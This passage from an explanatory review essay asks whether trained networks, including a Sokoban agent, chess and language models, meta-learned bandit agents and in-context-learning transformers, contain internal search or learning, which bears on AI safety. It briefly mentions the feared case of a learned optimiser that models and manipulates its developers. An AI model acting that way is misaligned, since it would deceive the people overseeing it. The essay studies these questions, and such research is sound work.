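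These weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, encode the game's rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so that a route can turn a corner. They are weaker than the straight ones, so the network tends to continue a route straight until something is in the way. Negative contributions at walls, targets and boxes stop a route from continuing past them.

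The same kernels also remove routes that fail. A wall produces negative activations at the end of a route, and the kernels spread these along the route just as they spread positive ones. In one test level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a fork, continued upwards, turned, and ran into a wall. Negative activations then spread back towards the fork and weakened the choice to go up. The other branch then grew and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near that wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

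They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square had faded next to a square with negative activity. Making the neighbour's activity positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels that hold distant plans, and in 48.9% in the channels for roughly the next ten steps. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activity in those channels.

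One of those uses is competition. Where a box could leave a square in two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and the more active one soon silences the other. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, but a slight advantage let one silence the other within two steps. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

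The channels for distant plans don't compete in this way, so the network can store two pushes over the same square at different times, for example one box going right first and another going down later. Once the first push is over, the stored plan for the second moves into the short-term channels.

Several experiments confirm that these channels do the work:

| Channels whose stored contents were deleted | Reduction in solve rate |
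|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The researchers deleted only what each channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the rest from the current picture. Comparing 57.6% with 10.5% overstates the difference a little, because the first figure covers more channels. With 37 channels in each group, the reductions are 41.3% and 10.5%, so the other channels also matter somewhat.

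In a second test on 10,000 moves, they changed the activity in the box and player channels to make the network take a different action, and succeeded 88.1% of the time. Changing only the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and changing only the player channels worked 53.2% of the time. The player-channel rate is lower partly because of the test, since those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Changing the channels that represent only the next action worked more than 98% of the time, but that result is little evidence about planning.

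Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. In the main network, the pattern of mutual suppression was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. This suggests that the mechanism develops easily in training, at least with this network design and this game.

### Whether the Sokoban network searches

The clearest internal sign of search is that the network represents competing options. It represents two routes for a box at the same time and discards one, which the researchers had not been able to show in 2024. Their probes that year may have hidden this because they were trained to predict a single direction for each square. The evidence that these representations affect the output is equally strong. Strengthening a route makes the network follow it, and removing the suppression of the rejected route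 leaves the choice unresolved.

It is harder to show that the network evaluates its plans. It checks whether part of a route runs into an obstacle, and the result spreads along the route, but it doesn't seem to score a finished route by its reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a 7-push route should score at least 0.6 points higher than a 13-push one. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues tested for this preference by preparing a hidden state that contained most of a 7-push route and most of a 13-push route, with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and kept the longer one. It kept the shorter one when three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter.

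So the network takes the route that connects first and arrives with the stronger activity. In normal play this is usually the shorter route, because both grow at the same speed. The network therefore behaves as if it were minimising length, although nothing in it measures length. Ties depend on an accident of the weights, which make the "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the "right" channels.

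*Path Channels* nevertheless concludes that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment do exist. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a path channel's activity at a square resembles an estimate of how good a push from that square would be. Targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones, and the network chooses the higher value. The authors add that these learned values differ from the training reward because they omit the penalty for each step, though the difference is harmless in this case.

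This is right about much of the mechanism but overstates how well the network fits the 2019 definition, which requires the objective to be explicitly represented. The network represents the targets' positions, which it must take as input because they differ from level to level. But the aim of getting boxes onto targets is spread over the weights that start routes at targets and stop them at walls. Wentworth's proposal for retargeting requires replacing one stored goal with another, and a developer who wanted the boxes in the corners could not simply do that here.

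The network can be searching even though it has no score for whole plans. Breadth-first search, for example, explores a maze outwards from the start, one step at a time in all directions, and stops when it reaches the goal. It finds a shortest path without comparing the lengths of complete paths, because no longer path can reach the goal first. The Sokoban network works in a similar way from both ends, but less systematically, and the strength of its activations can cause errors. It is fair to call it a mesa-searcher whose candidates are pieces of routes and whose test is whether they connect. It meets the strict 2019 definition only on a generous reading of "objective".

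Much of its play still seems to depend on heuristics. The routes show where each box will go but not the order in which to push the boxes, and the researchers can't yet explain how the network switches between them. Moving the player by one square or changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the network kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, removing one to make room for the other.

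The mechanism also has a limited range. Researchers tested the network on zigzag corridors, where the right route is obvious but long. It solved corridors up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger one, regardless of how much computing time it had. Activity fades as a route gets longer, and training on small boards never required it to last. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve corridors up to 25 by 25. The researchers could predict this repair from their account of the mechanism, which is good evidence for the account.

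### Chess in a single forward pass

The DRC network can return to a plan from one step to the next, and it applies the same weights each time. A standard transformer can do neither within a forward pass. NicholasKees and janus pointed out in 2022 that a search usually needs to apply the same evaluation procedure many times. Since a standard transformer's layers don't share weights, the network would have to learn a separate copy of the procedure for every layer that uses it. They also noted that transformers often seem to reach a rough answer in an early layer and refine it in later ones, which suggests that a learned search might start from candidate solutions and improve them.

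In their Sokoban work, Taufeeque and colleagues also examined a ResNet, which has no hidden state either. A probe on all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the figure for the recurrent network. The ResNet built its plan from scratch at every move, over its early and middle layers. It solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent network, despite having more than twice as many weights. A network can therefore represent a long plan without recurrence, though the lack of recurrence may make good plans harder to produce.

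Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-coded tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a token. They chose positions with one clearly best continuation. For each position, they replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly different position and measured how much this reduced the network's preference for the right move. Replacing the activations on squares that would matter only later in the continuation had an unusually large effect. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones.

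A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, basing its choice of move on a representation of future moves. It doesn't show that Leela compares alternatives, because following one forced line does not require weighing it against another. The FAR AI team thought Leela was probably planning too, but "not clearly doing iterative planning".

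Diogo Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*. He reported that the network processes information about moves up to seven moves ahead, that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position, and that there is evidence the network represents alternative lines as well as the main one. To establish that the network searches, researchers would also have to find where it evaluates those lines and show that changing an evaluation changes the move it chooses.

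In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to assign values to moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million weights to predict those values. The largest one, playing the move with the highest predicted value, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess.

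The title means that no hand-coded search runs while the network plays. Stockfish searched to produce the training data, so this is amortised computation on a large scale. The result shows that a fixed amount of computation per position is enough for very strong play, which supports those who expected heuristics to achieve a lot. It is not evidence of search or look-ahead inside the network, because playing strength doesn't reveal how the network computes its values. Jenner and colleagues' results on Leela are a reason not to assume that such a network only matches patterns.

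### Rhymes and graphs

Researchers long did not know whether language models prepare for tokens beyond the next one. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by having Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit".

The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of the first line, before the model had started the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line leading to that word. The planned word thus influences the words before it.

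This goes further than look-ahead along a single line, because the model represented two possible endings and switched to the second when the first was unavailable. But both words rhyme with "grab it", so a learned association would be enough to activate them. The experiment therefore shows look-ahead with more than one candidate, but it does not show that the model searched by drafting a line for each word and comparing the results. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this type hold only for the prompt researchers tested them on, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

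In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues tested whether small transformers can learn to search when given the best possible training data. Each problem was a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links, and the transformer had to find a path from one point to another. The researchers could generate practically unlimited examples, and they designed the data to offer few shortcuts. With suitable data, the transformers learned the task.

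The researchers found that, for every point in the graph, the network keeps a set of the points that can be reached from it. In each layer, if B is in A's set, the network can add everything in B's set to A's. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer, so six layers would be enough for a path of up to $2^6 = 64$ links. This is search in the computer scientist's sense, and much like the Sokoban network's method, because it explores many possibilities in parallel and tests whether they connect. However, it doesn't rank them by how good they are.

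The transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and neither making the networks larger nor letting them write out the search step by step solved this. The experiments still show that training can produce a real search procedure within a single forward pass, at least for small problems. They used small transformers trained only on graphs, so they don't establish what a large language model can do.

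## Learning that continues after the weights are frozen

The agents that started the argument in 2020 kept improving at a task after their weights were frozen. Demski called such a system a mesa-learner, a trained model that runs a learning procedure in its activations. A mesa-learner may search, by comparing the likely consequences of different actions, or it may only do simple arithmetic on past results.

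Demski introduced the term because mesa-controllers might sound harmless. A network that contains a reinforcement-learning algorithm could find new responses after training has ended, which a thermostat-like collection of rules can't. He had also read that the learned algorithm might use a model of its environment, which brought it closer to the searcher people feared, one that might model its developers and manipulate them. One commenter replied that Demski was "underestimating deep thermostats" and that most reinforcement-learning algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model anyway.

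### Agents trained on slot machines

Botvinick's group first published the effect in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). They trained a small recurrent network on two-armed bandits, the slot-machine problem that Demski uses in *Selection vs Control*. For each episode, a program picked each machine's win rate at random between 0 and 1 and kept both rates fixed for 100 pulls. Before every pull, the network received its previous choice, the reward from it and the number of the pull. The program reset the hidden state at the start of each episode, so the network could carry over what it had learned from earlier bandits only through its weights.

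After 20,000 episodes the researchers froze the weights and ran the network on 300 new bandits. They used half of these to pick the best five of 100 training configurations and the other half to measure performance. The network lost less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard methods for deciding when to try another machine and when to stay with the current one. It lost more than the Gittins index, which gives optimal play in problems of this kind. When the researchers withheld the reward from the network's input, it played no better than chance.

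In another experiment, the network had five pulls per episode on eleven machines. One of the first ten machines paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout indicated which machine paid 5 (a payout of 0.2 meant the second machine). A player who ignores the eleventh machine and tries the others in turn, staying on the good one if they find it, earns 11 on average. A player who starts with the eleventh earns an average of 0.55 from that pull and then 5 from each of the other four, or 20.55 in total. The trained network started with the eleventh machine, giving up immediate reward for information. This may not show foresight, because the informative machine was the same one in every episode, so the network could have learned the rule "pull the eleventh machine first, then pull the machine it indicates".

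Wang and colleagues also let the win rates change during an episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network gave recent results more weight when the rates changed quickly, as if it were adjusting its own learning rate. They concluded that its activations had come to implement "a second, quite separate RL procedure", suited to the tasks the network had trained on.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did closely related work at UC Berkeley and OpenAI at about the same time. Their figures show the average total reward over 1,000 bandits:

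| Machines | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The Gittins index is optimal for endless games in which later rewards count for less, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it, so the network could slightly beat it in short games. In the largest problem, the network did much worse than the index. The same network design matched the index when the researchers trained it to copy the index's choices, so reinforcement learning had failed to find a policy that the network could represent.

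In 2018 Botvinick's group at DeepMind applied the idea to the brain. The group proposed that the dopamine system helps the brain learn which past actions were worth repeating, and also trains the prefrontal cortex to work as a learning system of its own that learns quickly in new tasks. The group trained networks on tasks that monkeys had done in earlier experiments. The networks made choices similar to the monkeys', and the activity of some units seemed to track how valuable each option was.

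### A bandit worked by hand

The calculation an optimal player needs is quite simple. Suppose every win rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, and machine A has then paid out three times and failed once. If A's win rate is $p$, the probability of a record like this is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$. Averaging $p$ with these weights gives the estimated win rate:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^3(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{4}{6}$$

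In general, the estimate is the number of wins plus one, divided by the number of pulls plus two. The order of the wins and losses makes no difference.

The best choice depends on more than the current estimates. Suppose A has one win and one loss, B is untried, and two pulls remain. Both estimates are 1/2. If the player pulls A first, A's estimate rises to 3/5 after a win. After a loss it falls to 2/5, and the player switches to B. The expected total is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.05$. If the player pulls B first, B's estimate rises to 2/3 after a win, and the player switches to A after a loss. The expected total is about 1.08. B is the better first pull because the player knows less about it and so learns more from trying it.

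An optimal player therefore needs only each machine's wins and losses and the number of pulls left, not the full history. There are about 275 billion possible sequences of 19 pulls and their results, but only 1,540 possible sets of counts. A table with the best choice for every set of counts in a 20-pull game has 8,855 entries. Filling in the table requires comparing what each pull could lead to, as above, but a network that has learned its contents only has to keep count. In Millidge's terms, the comparison is then amortised. The network improves during the game with frozen weights because the counts in its hidden state change.

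### A test for planning

Wang and colleagues also used the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish two kinds of decision-making. A model-free system stores how much reward each action has produced. A model-based system evaluates actions by predicting where they lead, which would be a form of search.

The task works like a game with two buttons and two rooms. The left button leads to the red room 75% of the time and to the blue room otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which room is better changes from episode to episode. Suppose a player presses the left button, lands in the blue room, and gets a reward. A model-free player tends to press the left button again because pressing it led to a reward. A model-based player infers that the blue room is probably the better one and presses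 the right button, which usually leads there.

The trained network switched buttons in such cases, and its choices matched the model-based pattern perfectly. But the same choices follow from four stored rules:

| Room on the last trial | After a win | After no win |
|---|---|---|
| Red | press left | press right |
| Blue | press right | press left |

A network with these rules doesn't need to predict where either button leads, because the buttons work the same way in every episode and training can build that fact into the rules. Wang and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation can produce the same pattern, and they suspected that their network worked this way. They thought more varied tasks might produce a more explicit planner, and cited earlier work with recurrent networks trained on random mazes. For structured tasks,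 they expected learned procedures to fall in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL".

### Whether the result was surprising

Shah argued in 2020 that the result should surprise nobody. The network isn't given the win rates, so an optimal policy has to depend on past observations, and reinforcement learning tends to find policies close to the optimal one. He compared the agent to one playing the video game Pong, which uses observations of the ball to decide where to move. People call the behaviour "learning" in the bandit case because researchers have long studied bandits under that name. He considered the result roughly zero evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm.

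Duan and colleagues support him when they describe their method as a problem in which the task the agent faces is hidden from it. Their results qualify his claim that training finds near-optimal policies, since training fell short of the best available policy with 50 machines and 500 pulls. The experiments are therefore evidence about how well training works, though not about whether the trained network searches.

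Adam Scholl, who wrote the post about Botvinick's result, replied that the researchers knew reinforcement learning well and still described what they had found as a new learning algorithm. He cited the two-step task as evidence of look-ahead planning, which sounded to him like search. He attributed this test to the OpenAI group, but it comes from Wang and colleagues, who themselves doubted that it showed planning. He also found it hard to see how the agent in *RL²* could navigate mazes without doing something he would call search.

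In that experiment the agent had a first-person view of a small maze and two attempts to reach a target that stayed in the same place. Successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average, and successful second attempts took 39.1. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and explored again. Exploring a maze until the target comes into view is search in the territory, in Wentworth's sense. Returning to a remembered place may require internal planning or only a few stored turns, and the step counts are consistent with both.

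Scholl also argued that if the prefrontal cortex is a learning system trained by another learning system, and if it also searches, then learning systems that produce searching ones may be common. The first condition has some support. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Hattori and colleagues found that learning from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections within part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity. But the claim that the prefrontal cortex searches still rests on what people already believed about human planning, and the bandit networks provide no further evidence for it.

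Shah had no objection to calling the trained policy a learning algorithm. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly describes a fully trained agent of this kind as a free-standing algorithm that mimics the best possible policy. But Shah did object to people changing their minds about mesa-optimisation because of the result. Scholl had joked that he was becoming a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah answered that under such a broad definition, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser, so no experiment could make mesa-optimisation more likely. He seems right. He admitted he was puzzled that the researchers themselves had been surprised, and took their surprise as evidence that the result was less obvious than he had claimed.

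### Why a model would learn inside its activations

Demski at first found it odd that training would produce a second learning algorithm inside a system that already had one, but he thought of two possible reasons. If rewards are rare, an inner algorithm might learn faster by creating its own, more frequent rewards. The reason he thought more likely was that the outer algorithm might learn too slowly or adjust too little to the situation, in which case an inner algorithm could do better with its own learning rate.

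Another commenter saw no puzzle, because a narrow algorithm can always be more efficient than a general one. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a cube by running a general reinforcement-learning algorithm on many simulated versions of the hand. The resulting network adapted to a new version far faster than the general algorithm could have retrained it, but the network would be useless for playing Dota 2.

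Hubinger's proposed explanation is that the training algorithm can update the weights only after the model has acted and received its reward. If acting well requires working something out from what the model has just observed, that update comes too late, so the model has to work it out itself. In the first bandit experiments, for example, the training program processed 100 pulls at a time, the length of a whole episode, so each update came after the model had finished with that bandit.

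A commenter objected that developers could update the weights after every pull. Training could then store in the weights anything the model would otherwise keep in memory for the next pull. Hubinger's argument would apply only to what happens within a single step, which the commenter wouldn't call learning. Hubinger gave language modelling as a counterexample, since predicting the rest of a text requires working out from the prompt what its writer is trying to do. The commenter accepted this, and imagined giving a future model new mathematical definitions and asking it for original proofs. But this kind of learning doesn't require a reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the model. Hubinger had said he was deliberately using the word "learning" vaguely, and his argument shows that a model has to respond to new information in time to use it, but not what kind of procedure the model uses.

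The commenter's own explanation was that changing weights by gradient descent is a poor way to keep track of what happens during an episode. The formula for the estimated win rate illustrates this. If a machine's estimate is $\hat p$ after $n$ pulls and the next result is $r$ (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), the new estimate is

$$\hat p + \frac{r - \hat p}{n + 3}$$

The first result moves the estimate a third of the way towards what happened, the fifth moves it a seventh of the way, and the hundredth hardly moves it. The network only has to count to do this, though an observer could describe it as a learning algorithm that lowers its own learning rate. Activations can change directly from one set of counts to the next, whereas gradient descent would have to make the same change by small steps through a large space of weights, which may not contain a convenient path.

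### From a weather forecast to a general learner

Whether a network has learned to learn also depends on where we draw the line between learning and ordinary prediction. Demski illustrated this with a series of imaginary climates. In the first, rain always lasts exactly two days. A trained forecaster that sees rain after a sunny day predicts rain for the next day, and nobody would say that it has learned anything new.

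Suppose that in the second climate, half of all days are rainy and each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. With no information about today, the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. Once it sees a rainy day, it raises this to 80%. A researcher could call this one-shot learning of the "rainy day" task, although the forecaster is applying a fixed rule.

In the third climate, rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, say 60% after one rainy day, 70% after two and 80% after three. The forecaster's weights are frozen, but it gets steadily better at predicting rain as it sees more rainy days, so a graph of its accuracy would look like a learning curve.

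In the last climate, the rules change over time. In some weeks rain and sun alternate, in others long spells become more likely to end, and sometimes the weather repeats a pattern such as rain, rain, sun. To predict well, the forecaster has to work out from recent days which rules apply, so its model of the weather starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski thought that, at some level of variety, learning one general way of adapting might be easier than learning every pattern separately.

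He didn't think this necessarily made the forecaster a mesa-optimiser, since it could be a single very good model with no other model or agent inside it. It can also reach the last climate without search. It could keep a score for each pattern it knows, lower the score when the pattern predicts badly, and weight the patterns' predictions by those scores. The patterns are explanations of the weather, and the forecaster doesn't choose them for what they would achieve.

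### Recognising a task or learning it

Demski wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for systems that have a general-purpose learning algorithm. A system with a very good conditional model (one that predicts what comes next given what it has seen) might only be doing task location, which means using the input to recognise which already learned task applies. Recognising a task takes much less information than learning it. For example, "2 ? 2 = 4" fits both addition and multiplication, but adding "3 ? 2 = 5" rules out multiplication. A model that can already add and multiply then performs perfectly after two examples, without learning any arithmetic from them.

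Demski credited this reading of GPT-3 to nostalgebraist, a blogger who argued in *GPT-3* (2020) that the model was "just a bigger GPT-2". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had presented the gains from examples as a major result of scaling up. In Demski's summary, nostalgebraist thought it unlikely that GPT-3 learned arithmetic from the examples in a prompt, and more likely that the examples showed it that the current text was arithmetic. GPT-3's small gains from examples on CoQA fit this reading well but don't rule out learning on other tasks.

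Demski found the boundary very unclear. When GPT-3 writes a parody of Harry Potter in a particular style after a short demonstration, it relies heavily on what it learned about the books and the style in training. It couldn't learn to do the same in an alien language without new training. But the combination may be new, and GPT-3 does it well with very little demonstration. Another commenter thought the two differ only in degree, like warm and hot water, and suggested that human reasoning might itself be a very good conditional model.

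Demski said he had no idea whether the bandit agents were truly learning or only had a good model of their training tasks. Wang and colleagues' experiments help with this question because the team also trained agents on pairs of machines whose win rates always added up to 1. In the "easy" version, the rates were 0.9 and 0.1. This was task location with two possible tasks, because the agent only had to find out which machine had which rate. One win on machine A makes it 90% likely that A is the good one, and two wins make it almost 99% likely.

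Agents trained on this version also did well when the first machine's rate could be anything between 0 and 1. Because the two rates add up to 1 in both versions, the same rule is optimal in both. A loss on B is as good a sign for A as a win on A, so the agent can add A's wins to B's losses, add B's wins to A's losses, and choose the machine with the higher total. On machines with unrelated rates, these agents did worse than agents trained on such machines. They had learned a procedure that worked for win rates they had not seen in training, as long as the machines were related in the same way as in training.

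In another experiment, based on work with monkeys, two pictures appeared on each trial and one of them always earned the reward. The agents had never seen the test pictures, but the best trained agents chose correctly from the second trial on, whichever picture they had picked first. They already knew the game and learned only which picture earned the reward. A yes-or-no answer to whether a system learns its task in context can therefore be too coarse, since only part of the task may be new.

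The difference matters for safety when developers rely on a system's inability to do something. A commenter on the Botvinick post argued that a system that learns while it runs may acquire abilities its developers did not expect. Restricting it to tasks it already knows might not help much, because developers can misjudge how far its existing abilities extend. In a small example of this, the rule learned by the agents trained on the easy bandits also worked on bandits with quite different win rates.

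### Comparing internal states with an ideal player

In 2020, one commenter explained the bandit results by a rule based on the last ten steps, which was a plausible account of the networks' behaviour. Another commenter replied that earlier theoretical and experimental work suggested the networks instead tracked the statistics an ideal player would need. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested this by comparing the networks' internal states with those of an ideal player.

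The experiments used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps and each with a known Bayes-optimal solution. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probabilities for each possible task, updates them exactly after each observation, and then makes the prediction or choice with the best expected result. The trained networks behaved almost identically to these agents. Networks trained from different random starting weights converged on the same behaviour.

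To compare the internal workings of the two systems, the researchers treated each as a machine that changes state with each observation. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B can be translated into a state of A so that the two stay in step and give the same outputs. For example, an ideal predictor of a biased coin only needs to count heads and tails. It is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, and if all biases were equally likely at first, it gives heads a probability of 3/5 on the next flip. If a recurrent network ends up in a different state after each of these sequences, both states can still be translated into the ideal predictor's single state. The reverse translation fails because one state would have to become two.

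Mikulik and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They trained a small neural network to translate states, and the ideal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the ideal agents accurately. The researchers suspected that the networks keep details they don't need, such as the order of events, because training doesn't penalise this.

In the bandit task controls, even untrained networks had states that translated well into the ideal agent's. An untrained recurrent network with many units tends to enter a different state after each history, so a good enough translator can recover the counts even though the network doesn't use them. Similar states are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too. The translator also does some calculation of its own, which makes it harder to tell how directly the network stores the counts.

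Even so, this is better evidence about the mechanism than a learning curve. It makes a crude rule based on the last few results implausible and suggests that the networks keep something close to the counts in the worked example. It doesn't suggest that they search, because the study's ideal bandit player used Gittins indices that the researchers had calculated in advance, and simply chose the machine with the higher index on each pull. A network that closely resembles this player could be a mesa-learner whose comparisons all took place before it started to play.

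Mikulik and colleagues warned that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to find it. Later, in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) used meta-learning to train a recurrent network that selects its own computations, weighing their benefit against the resources they use. In simple choice tasks, it approximated the algorithms and internal representations of optimal models. Deciding what to compute before acting is closer to search than counting wins is, but Chen and colleagues designed their model to do this, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a network that does.

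## In-context learning as optimisation

One explanation for in-context learning in transformers is that gradient descent on the weights has produced an optimiser that runs inside the forward pass. On this hypothesis, the network uses the examples in its input as training data for a small model held in its activations, and adjusts that model by gradient descent. The evidence for this is good in small networks trained on artificial problems and much weaker in language models.

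### A gradient step written as attention

The basic construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose each example is an input $x_i$ with a target $y_i$, and the internal model predicts $\hat y = w \cdot x$. Its squared error on the examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

The gradient is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. If $w$ starts at zero, this is just $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

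$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention layer computes almost the same sum. It multiplies each earlier token by learned matrices to get a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and it gets a query $q$ from the token it is updating. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and adds up the values, weighted by the results. Standard transformers first pass the dot products through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention omits the softmax and computes $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q)$. If the keys are the inputs, the values are the targets and the query is the new input, this sum is the prediction above, apart from the factor $\eta$, which the layer's weights can supply.

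Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule "double the input", the query is 3, and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot products of the inputs with the query are 3 and 6, so the weighted targets are 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. Multiplying their sum, 30, by the learning rate gives a prediction of 3, half the correct answer of 6.

A second layer can take a second step without storing $w$, because the first layer also subtracts the internal model's new prediction from each example's target. Since $w$ is 1 after the first step, the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, which are the remaining errors. Attention over these gives 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, and adding this to 3 gives 4.5. Each further layer halves the distance to 6.

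The learning rate is part of the weights, so training can tune it. A rate of 0.2 would reach 6 in one step here, but the best rate depends on the size of the inputs. With the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, one step at a rate of 0.1 gives $w = 4$ and a prediction of 12.

### What trained layers do

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with a new linear function to infer, usually from ten examples. The trained layer had the same average error as one gradient step at the best learning rate, and its predictions responded to changes in the query in the same way. When the researchers corrected for scale and averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, the resulting layer worked just as well. On inputs larger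 than those in training, the errors of the layer and gradient descent rose together, as the overshoot to 12 would suggest.

This is strong evidence about how the layer works, but the layer is so simple that it can compute few functions that would help with the task. A match with one gradient step is therefore less surprising than it would be in a larger network.

Networks with two and five layers did better than two and five steps of ordinary gradient descent, respectively. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a learning rate small enough for the steep direction makes little progress in the shallow one. The researchers matched the deeper networks with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to reduce this imbalance. A critic objected that GD++ has extra parameters, ten for the five-layer network,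 that the researchers could adjust until it fitted.

The match was also worse with softmax attention. In the worked example, a softmax turns the dot products 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer outputs about 3.9, close to the second example's target of 4. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can't reach 6 unless another part of the network rescales it.

### The same sum as a running memory

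Linear attention doesn't need to keep the examples. The query appears in every term of the sum, so the layer can add up the products of values and keys as they arrive, and multiply by the query at the end:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = G_t\, q_t$$

In the example, $G$ goes from 0 to 2 to 10, and the prediction is 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3, as before. In general $G$ is a matrix whose size doesn't depend on how many examples have arrived, so it is a hidden state, and linear attention is a recurrent network written in another form. Softmax attention can't be rearranged this way because it has to combine each key with the query before summing.

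$G$ contains enough information for one step from zero. Further steps also depend on how much the inputs vary, which a second running matrix can record:

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + k_t k_t^{\top}$$

In the example, $H$ is 1 + 4 = 5, and dividing 10 by 5 gives $w = 2$, the exact solution. Two running matrices are therefore enough to find the best linear fit to any number of examples without revisiting earlier ones.

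### Transformers trained to predict sequences

The 2022 networks were trained on regression, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. To get closer to language modelling, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest version, each element was a point, and the next point was a matrix times the current one, plus noise. The matrix was fixed within a sequence but random for each new sequence, so memorising one would not help. In two dimensions, for example, the matrix could be a rotation, and the network would have to infer the angle from the earlier points. In harder versions, the network saw only part of each state, or the rule was nonlinear.

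The researchers expected early layers to pair each element with the one after it, which creates a training set, and later layers to fit a linear rule to the pairs. Probes supported the pairing. After the first layer, they could recover the previous element from a token's activations almost perfectly, but they did much worse on elements further back. When the network saw only part of each state, the first layer kept several earlier elements, which together can make up for the missing information.

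The evidence about the fitting is more mixed. A single linear layer again performed one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could describe each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, but they found the formula hard to interpret as optimisation. They therefore used probes on these networks and on standard transformers with softmax. The probes predicted the next element better at later layers and later in the sequence, as they should if the network gradually improves an internal model. Using other probes, the researchers found that the inputs were transformed in the way fast gradient descent requires.

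The error of three-layer and seven-layer standard transformers also fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the transformers, so this match is better evidence than the one with GD++. But the probes alone are weak evidence, since any good predictor might get closer to the answer from layer to layer. In a talk the same year, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) called the setting "very, very toyish" and said the probe result he was showing was cherry-picked.

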